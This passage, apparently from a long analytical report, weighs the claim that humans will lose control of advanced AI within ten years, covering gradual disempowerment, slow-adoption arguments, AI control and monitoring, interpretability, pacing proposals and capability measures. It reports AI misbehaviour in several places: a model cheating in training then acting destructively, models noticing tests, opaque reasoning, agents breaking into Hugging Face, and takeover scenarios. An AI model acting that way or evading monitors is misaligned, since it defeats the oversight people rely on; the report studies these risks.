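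Jan Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in them. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution, while the nominal head approves what the AI proposes. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, and pointed to the execution of Charles I. The history does seem to fit a struggle better than a gradual loss of power. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why human owners would not keep a small share of the wealth forever. He worries more about voters, because he expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge and then find no workable way to keep that promise under competition.

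If the notes are right, the claim that humans will lose control of advanced AI within about ten years is false as worded, because some humans would still control it. Most people might not feel the difference between that and no human having control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect it to fail once the state no longer needs workers and can use AI to pre-empt unrest. Opposition would probably begin much earlier than that, while people could still withhold their labour and their votes still counted.

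### Whether ten years is enough

Most people who make this argument are thinking of a period longer than ten years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes elections losing their substance over thirty years. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100. That estimate includes sudden takeovers, and he thinks a long comfortable period might come first.

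Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040. If the risk is spread evenly over that decade, about 24 points fall between 2030 and 2036, which is alarming but well below 50%.

People could lose control of AI years before anyone is harmed by it, so the loss could come within ten years even if the harm comes later. But AI would have to replace people throughout business and government by 2036, and people would have to be unable to reverse the change. Most of the people who did these jobs without AI in the early 2020s will still be of working age then, and they will still have some of their skills, though these will have faded.

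Faster AI progress could bring a gradual handover forward, but it could also cut it short. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* assumes fairly broad use of AI, which he says becomes less likely the faster AI improves. In comments under the essay, he added that the slow phase might look "pretty brief" to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. Carl Shulman replied that a partial loss of control seems unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who could no longer repair it would soon lose their remaining control. For a purely gradual loss of control by 2036, AI would therefore have to improve fast enough to displace people almost everywhere, but not so fast that a takeover comes first.

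A mixture of handover and takeover is easier to fit into ten years than a complete handover. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people hand over some control and then alignment fails, or a much faster takeover interrupts the process. By then, people would already have given AI access to important systems, and fewer of them would be able to run those systems without it. This case involves both a handover and a takeover, so adding the chances of the two would count it twice.

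## The case that AI will spread too slowly for control to be lost in ten years

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that a change as large as a complete handover to AI would take several decades, however fast AI improves in the laboratory. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but they call it "normal" because they think it will change the world as electricity did, through a slow process that people can steer.

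Narayanan gave the current version of the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. He said it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. This is a weaker claim than in the original essay, where he and Kapoor said their argument would apply even if progress in AI methods could be sped up without limit.

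### Four stages

Narayanan divides the path from an invention to its economic effects into four stages, which he illustrates with software engineering. Researchers first improve the methods, here language models. Companies then build products, such as coding agents, because hardly anyone can do much with a model alone. Early adopters learn to use the products well, which for programmers meant dropping some sloppy habits. Finally, organisations and whole industries reorganise around the technology. Narayanan says this last stage takes decades and has barely started, even in software.

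A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. To build a useful product for lawyers or doctors, a company also has to learn things those professions have never written down and connect the model to old computer systems. Regulators may have to change rules that forbid the product, and some of those rules exist for good reasons.

His main historical example is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts and gears carried its power to every machine. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the engine and keeping everything else, which didn't work. They benefited once they understood that they could send electric power wherever they wanted and so lay out the building around an assembly line. This change required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers, and took 40 years.

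If AI spread on the same schedule as factory electrification, starting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it would be about a third of the way through by 2036. But one precedent isn't enough to predict how long AI will take. Electrifying a factory meant buying and installing machinery, whereas a firm can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. Firms still have to reorganise work, which was slow with electricity, and nobody knows whether that has to take as long when AI can help plan it.

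### Why high-stakes fields wait

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their description of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators then make that caution a legal requirement.

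The need for safety also slows learning. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, which it could do because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn by crashing.

Narayanan's group has tried to measure the unreliability that holds users back. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. If it instead fails at random 30% of the time on every task, the company can hardly use it without checking all of its work. Both agents get the same score on the benchmarks the group examined. Using about a dozen measures of consistency, robustness and similar qualities, the group tested models that three leading companies had released over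 roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without supervision.

The argument about reliability is the best part of this case because it explains why impressive models have displaced so few workers, even if managers are neither foolish nor timid. It is also the part most likely to go out of date, since AI companies can work on reliability and have strong commercial reasons to do so.

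### Why people would stay in charge

In Narayanan's account, AI does more and more of the work while people move into directing and checking it. He compares a future office worker to a crane operator, who decides where loads go while the crane lifts them. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it when it fails. AI has shortened the coding step, which was perhaps a third of the job. If writing code took no time and nothing else changed, engineers would finish only about 1.5 times as much work (1 ÷ ⅔).

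He adds that making work cheaper often increases demand for it. There are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when Hinton predicted they would be practically extinct within five years, and they are keen users of AI. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable even though machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago.

People can keep their jobs and still lose control. The manager in the purchasing example kept her job after losing any real say, and a crane operator stays in charge mainly because a crane has no plans of its own. Narayanan accepts that people could lose control. He regards AI that owns and runs companies as a catastrophe even if it is perfectly aligned, and he expects preventing it to take hard political work. He also warns that using agents as black boxes would lead people to give up control gradually. Partly to avoid this himself,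 he says, he spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects, which is more time than most workers can spare. He and the researchers who fear gradual disempowerment describe much the same danger, but they disagree about how much time people have and how likely people are to use it.

### What the adoption figures show

By 2026 AI was widely used, but its effects were still hard to find in economic statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the US Federal Reserve, mostly in June. They found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some evidence that AI was affecting people early in their careers. AI's effect on productivity also looked small, and the recent rise in American productivity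 growth had mostly begun before the current technology. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

Economists disagree about that rise. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Stanford researcher said in February that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which productivity falls while firms pay to reorganise and rises once they finish. The Economist put growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just under the long-run average, in an article reprinted as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, started from a measured rate of about 2.5% and argued that the apparent boom vanishes after adjustments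 for the business cycle. The differences between these estimates are about as large as the effect economists are trying to detect.

The most recent estimate comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The figure is low because he assumes that three quarters of the investment goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. It includes spending on AI but not what AI does for its users, so by itself it is not evidence of slow adoption. His comment on productivity is more relevant. He believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

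Counts of users can also exaggerate how much people depend on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The share has probably risen a good deal since then.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect all this in 2026, but their opponents would expect roughly the same. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will spread gradually until it can do nearly everything people do, and that events will then move very fast. Weak productivity figures are therefore good evidence against anyone who said AI would already have replaced most office workers, but poor evidence about how far AI will have spread by 2034.

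### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered the essay in mid-2025, arguing in part that AI can speed up its own adoption. People can consult a language model much as they would a junior colleague, without waiting for their employer to buy and install anything. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but their doctors can start using a chatbot right away. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption and the most cautious institutions matter little. It also expects more capable AI to help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

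The figures on doctors and lawyers show that AI can spread informally much faster than the sepsis example suggests. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for mistakes is still the one who treats the patient. Asking for advice is far from depending on it, although dependence could begin with a habit of asking. The point about red tape is weaker because the group is talking about superintelligence. It describes how adoption might speed up after superintelligence is built, which is not a reason to expect superintelligence soon.

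The group's stronger objection is that AI companies can use their own systems as soon as they finish them. These companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, and they do not need to wait for hospitals, courts or factories to adopt it. If AI research is the use that matters most, decades of slow adoption elsewhere will not delay it. Narayanan accepts that companies may automate much of this research, but he denies that superintelligence would follow automatically, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Treatments for disease, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

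Clinical trials are an obstacle to curing cancer, but it is less clear that anything comparable would slow an AI system that was trying to take control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, and they rely on society's defences, rather than slow adoption, to limit that danger. A misaligned AI would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it either, so the argument from slow adoption is much stronger against a complete handover by 2036 than against a takeover. It still has some force against a takeover, since AI has less to seize if people have not yet connected it to power grids, weapons and payment systems.

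### LeCun's argument about missing abilities

Yann LeCun disputes the first premise, that AI will surpass people in the abilities that give power. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and led AI research at Meta until late 2025. He argues that today's leading systems are the wrong kind of machine because they are built around language, and text leaves out most of what people and animals know about how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

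LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what the world will be like after an AI system takes an action. A system with such a model can plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. In a lecture at Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His own company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

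On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps he does not yet fully understand.

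When Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes fair objections to this comparison: the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of experience of the world, and driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

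The proof makes it hard to argue that language models only rearrange what they have read. In March, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving the problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But LeCun had always granted that these models are good with symbols, and mathematics is written in symbols that a computer can check for correctness. Perhaps this ability extends only a little beyond mathematics and code. LeCun would then be right about household robots and much ordinary work, even if AI outclassed every living mathematician.

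Even then, his argument would give limited reason to think humans will keep control. An AI that could not clear a table might still be better than any person at hacking, which is done with code, and at persuasion, which is done mostly with words. But it would need people, or much better robots, to keep the power stations running.

LeCun also offers little reason to think that the missing abilities are more than ten years away. He told a conference in June that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" next year, but he hopes that his own company's approach will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". Someone can believe that current methods are insufficient and still expect AGI before 2036. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, including ways for AI to learn continuously and from a few examples, but he still gives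 it a 50% chance within the decade, Fortune (2026) reports.

### What the two camps agree on, and what would prove them wrong

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November their two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning on the job and working on their own. They think strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres,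 nuclear weapons or government decisions.

Both sides expected strong AGI to arrive in 2029 at the earliest, and most people to still have jobs then. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but, at the end of 2029, still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris. High benchmark scores therefore don't count against either side.

Two of the predictions already look doubtful. The first was that AI would be unable to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues saw mounting evidence that agents could do so on certain kinds of task. The second was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A mathematician chose Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so this prediction may survive on a strict reading, but it still has more than two years to run. Both groups made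 these predictions, but a failure would count more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* team said they only barely agreed with this part of the statement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. Weaker evidence against it could appear by 2030. If hospitals or banks were by then letting general-purpose agents do high-stakes work unsupervised, with good results, the reliability gap would have closed much faster than Narayanan expects. An industry fully reorganised around AI would be even stronger evidence, because he thinks that takes decades.

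The strongest evidence against the view behind *AI 2027* would be if AI companies automated nearly all of their research and progress hardly accelerated, which would suggest that the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. The absence of strong AGI at the end of 2030 would be weaker evidence. When they signed the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI as likely as not by 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Suppose the earliest forecast gives it a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and the normal-technology view gives it 5% (an invented figure). For a reader who started out undecided between the two, its absence would favour the normal-technology view by only about two to one, while its arrival would favour the *AI 2027* view by ten to one.

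## The case that very capable AI can be kept under control

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees with Christiano about much of what makes AI dangerous. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a very strong chance that within a few years companies would have AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks these systems would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they tried. He therefore accepts the first two premises of the ten-year claim, but he disputes the other two, because he doubts that AI is bound to attempt a takeover and thinks people can still prevent one. He calls the odds good, but only if people act "decisively and carefully", and by September he had decided that this meant slowing down.

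### Why AI might not seek power

Amodei thinks people who make the usual argument that AI will take over mistake a neat story about incentives for a proof. They reason that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, power is useful for nearly all of them, and so the model learns a general habit of seeking power and applies it to the real world. This assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best, but Anthropic's researchers find their models much messier than that. A model first learns to imitate many kinds of people from an enormous amount of human writing. Later training mostly selects among those characters, and it can also teach the model how to go about its work. A model trained to act like a conscientious employee might not seek power even where power would help.

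This is a good answer to the claim that training inevitably produces power-seeking. It doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely, and Amodei doesn't say it does. Models learn from writing that includes a lot of science fiction about machines that rebel, and he worries that a model could pick up that character too. The answer also has a gap where Christiano's argument is strongest. If companies keep doing more reinforcement learning, habits learned from grades may come to outweigh characters learned from human writing, and nobody knows how much reinforcement learning that would take.

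For now, models mostly do what people ask. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once. Over more than a billion decisions, the company's monitors blocked about one in 47,000. A slower, later check of selected records flagged one or two in every 1,000, a rate 50 to 100 times as high. Neither figure includes anything the monitors missed, and even the lower rate comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions. Still, an employee who did something forbidden once in 47,000 decisions would seem very reliable. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage one bad decision can do, and Anthropic warns that the damage could grow as it automates more of its work.

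### Finding faults and fixing them

Amodei's plan starts with training. Anthropic gives Claude a "constitution", a document explaining the values and character the company wants it to have, because he thinks a character carries over to new situations better than a list of rules. The company then looks for faults and corrects them. In one experiment, researchers told a model not to cheat in training but left cheating possible. The model cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers stopped the destructive behaviour by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, since that would help them understand their training tasks. The behaviour had apparently come from the model treating itself as a rule-breaker.

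Developers can fix some faults once they know about them. But Amodei concedes that there are probably a vast number of such faults, and that some may become visible only when it is too late.

There is some evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the scores of four recent Claude models on an automated test of misalignment, where lower is better. The scores fall steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that models have also become more aware that researchers are testing them, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

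Companies could also use AI to monitor other AI. Amodei doubts that this would be enough, because companies train their models in similar ways and the monitor might share the fault it was supposed to catch. Kaplan is more hopeful. He thinks separate monitoring models can still catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make them stronger as the main models grow. They could both be right, since a monitor can recognise such misconduct without having good values itself, but it would be much less useful against a slow and subtle plan.

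Interpretability research might help there. It tries to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, without relying on what the model writes. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding the part that is about to fail. In December, however, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work, which had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

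Anthropic, which has a narrower aim, has developed a useful way to translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and it already bases some of its working monitors on this. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. But they are becoming more necessary, because the easier method, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

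According to Financial Express, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one, though he considers the risk from current models low. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, the company's chief executive, who says only that the problem can be solved. But Amodei also expects extremely capable AI within a few years, so without a plan, Anthropic needs either a rapid breakthrough or more time.

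AI itself might provide the breakthrough, which is also Christiano's remaining hope. It already helps with security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei said that AI was uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry. But a programmer can usually check whether a security flaw is real, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would stay obedient once it no longer had to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring but probably not fast enough, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He thinks AI-driven research could lead to a rapid series of advances in basic training methods as soon as 2027.

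### Proposals to buy time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He believes researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

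In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before training a model and to host outside evaluators with access like that of employees. His other proposals, listed in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, include letting regulators block training and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

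Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It adds that the company's share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay was probably real. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be built safely, and that evaluators at the leading companies are not getting all the access they were promised. Outside access matters more than a six-week delay, because without it nobody can check whether a company is keeping its other promises.

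On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. One reason they give for the limits is that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Amodei's technical defences don't address this problem. Altman and Brockman's proposal is therefore closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment than most company statements are.

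Musk made a simpler proposal in July. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he wants the leading companies to talk every few weeks and give each other a week or two to examine new models before release. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem a rival had raised. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults in each other's products, but they also have a motive to go easy on each other if they all want to release something risky. A review just before release also does little about models still inside the company, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

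Other proposals would take much longer. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving has called for pacing development over 10 to 15 years, which would put the last stages between 2036 and 2041. If governments managed that, the ten-year claim would probably be false because the most dangerous systems would not exist in time. The AI Futures Project described where a race might lead in *AI 2027* and has published a counterpart, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, an international effort controls when companies may develop AI above given levels of ability, and countries coordinate before the United States does much to regulate its own companies. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in practice it may be better to begin with American rules and extend them abroad.

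### The problem of measurement

An agreed limit needs a measure that every company can apply. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Before each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss.

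OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote, shows OpenAI's models improving on a measure where lower is better, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and now to below 0.8, where striking abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared. He expects more new abilities at around 0.7 but does not know what they will be. This makes a limit hard to choose, since nobody can say in advance what a model just inside it will be able to do, and it is a reason to set the first limit cautiously.

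Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability:

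| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. His third objection, the most worrying for safety, is that companies unable to improve pretraining would probably do more reinforcement learning instead. Badly designed rewards teach agents to chase scores, so the limit might encourage the kind of training that Christiano fears most.

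He would prefer a combination of measures: tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, a record of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based in the companies. This combination would be harder to game than a single number but also harder to agree on. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores are difficult to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that the OpenAI proposal also leaves open what safety milestone would let a company pass the first limit and who would check it. An agreement is still possible, but by December 2026 the companies had agreed only that limits were needed and had not settled what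 to limit.

### What governments have done

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The same month, his administration showed that it could also compel an AI company to act. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It cited national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as undefined. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and did not restore them until 1 July. Export controls work quickly, but governments designed them to keep technology from foreigners. They are a poor tool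 for preventing loss of control, because a misaligned model is just as dangerous when its users are American.

On 29 September Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Amodei, Brockman and Musk among the signatories. The signatories committed their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It also names no common auditor and no standard way to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can largely choose how strict to be.

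No international agreement limits how capable AI may become. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for international pacing. The United States and China planned talks on AI for September, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss pacing there. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help after an accident but would not slow development. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments also prepare ways to verify each other's compliance, without which neither could safely accept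 a limit.

### Whether they could act in time

A company that slows down by itself loses customers to its rivals. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether others were being as careful. Companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid some such agreements. Amodei therefore wants governments to allow limited exemptions from that law for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. An American law could solve most of this problem among American companies.

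China is a harder problem. Amodei wants to give researchers another year or two, but he estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If China kept going at full speed, the United States would use up its lead before researchers had all that time. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which might widen the gap. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That seems right for companies that copy American models, but less so for any that make advances on their own.

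The smaller measures would not move the date much. If a company trained ten more generations of models before 2036 and waited 90 days after each, the waits would add up to about two and a half years, but the company could keep using older models for research in the meantime. The waits would be more useful as a chance to find dangerous faults in a model before it helps design the next one.

In 2026 the US government took two leading models off the market within days, and two leading companies chose to delay work. This counts against the strongest version of Musk's view that nothing can stop AI progress. But the government's order kept the models offline for less than three weeks, and Anthropic's delay lasted about six weeks. Nobody has yet tried to hold back the whole industry for a year, and governments might not try until there is a serious accident of the kind Jeremie Harris expects.

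In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters with strong records also gave a 50% chance by 2030. The order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. It did not count as such a restriction, because the company had already released the models, but it might have persuaded some of the panel to expect one sooner.

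Restricting one release is also much easier than controlling the development of AI. If a government blocked the sale of a model, the company that built it could still run it internally and use it to help design its successor. To prevent that, regulators would need authority over training and internal use. Amodei is asking for them to have this authority, but the American arrangements of 2026 do not provide it.

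## How fast AI abilities are growing

How fast AI is improving affects both how long governments have to gain that authority and whether the first premise of the ten-year claim is true, that AI surpasses people in the abilities that give power. No single measure covers all of these abilities, and the best-known one mostly covers software work, so anyone who uses it has to guess how well its results apply to the others.

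### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed rating an AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues worked at METR, which later examined Anthropic's private data.

The tasks are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can mark. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,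 write as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. A better agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. When *p* is 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which in the original study was about five times shorter.

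The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long agents take, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures were therefore predictable, and Narayanan thinks companies can work around predictable failures much more easily than unpredictable ones.

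### The trend and where it leads

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 reached about four minutes in March 2023, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, the highest figure on the tasks METR was then using. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the long run, but about every 131 days since 2023.

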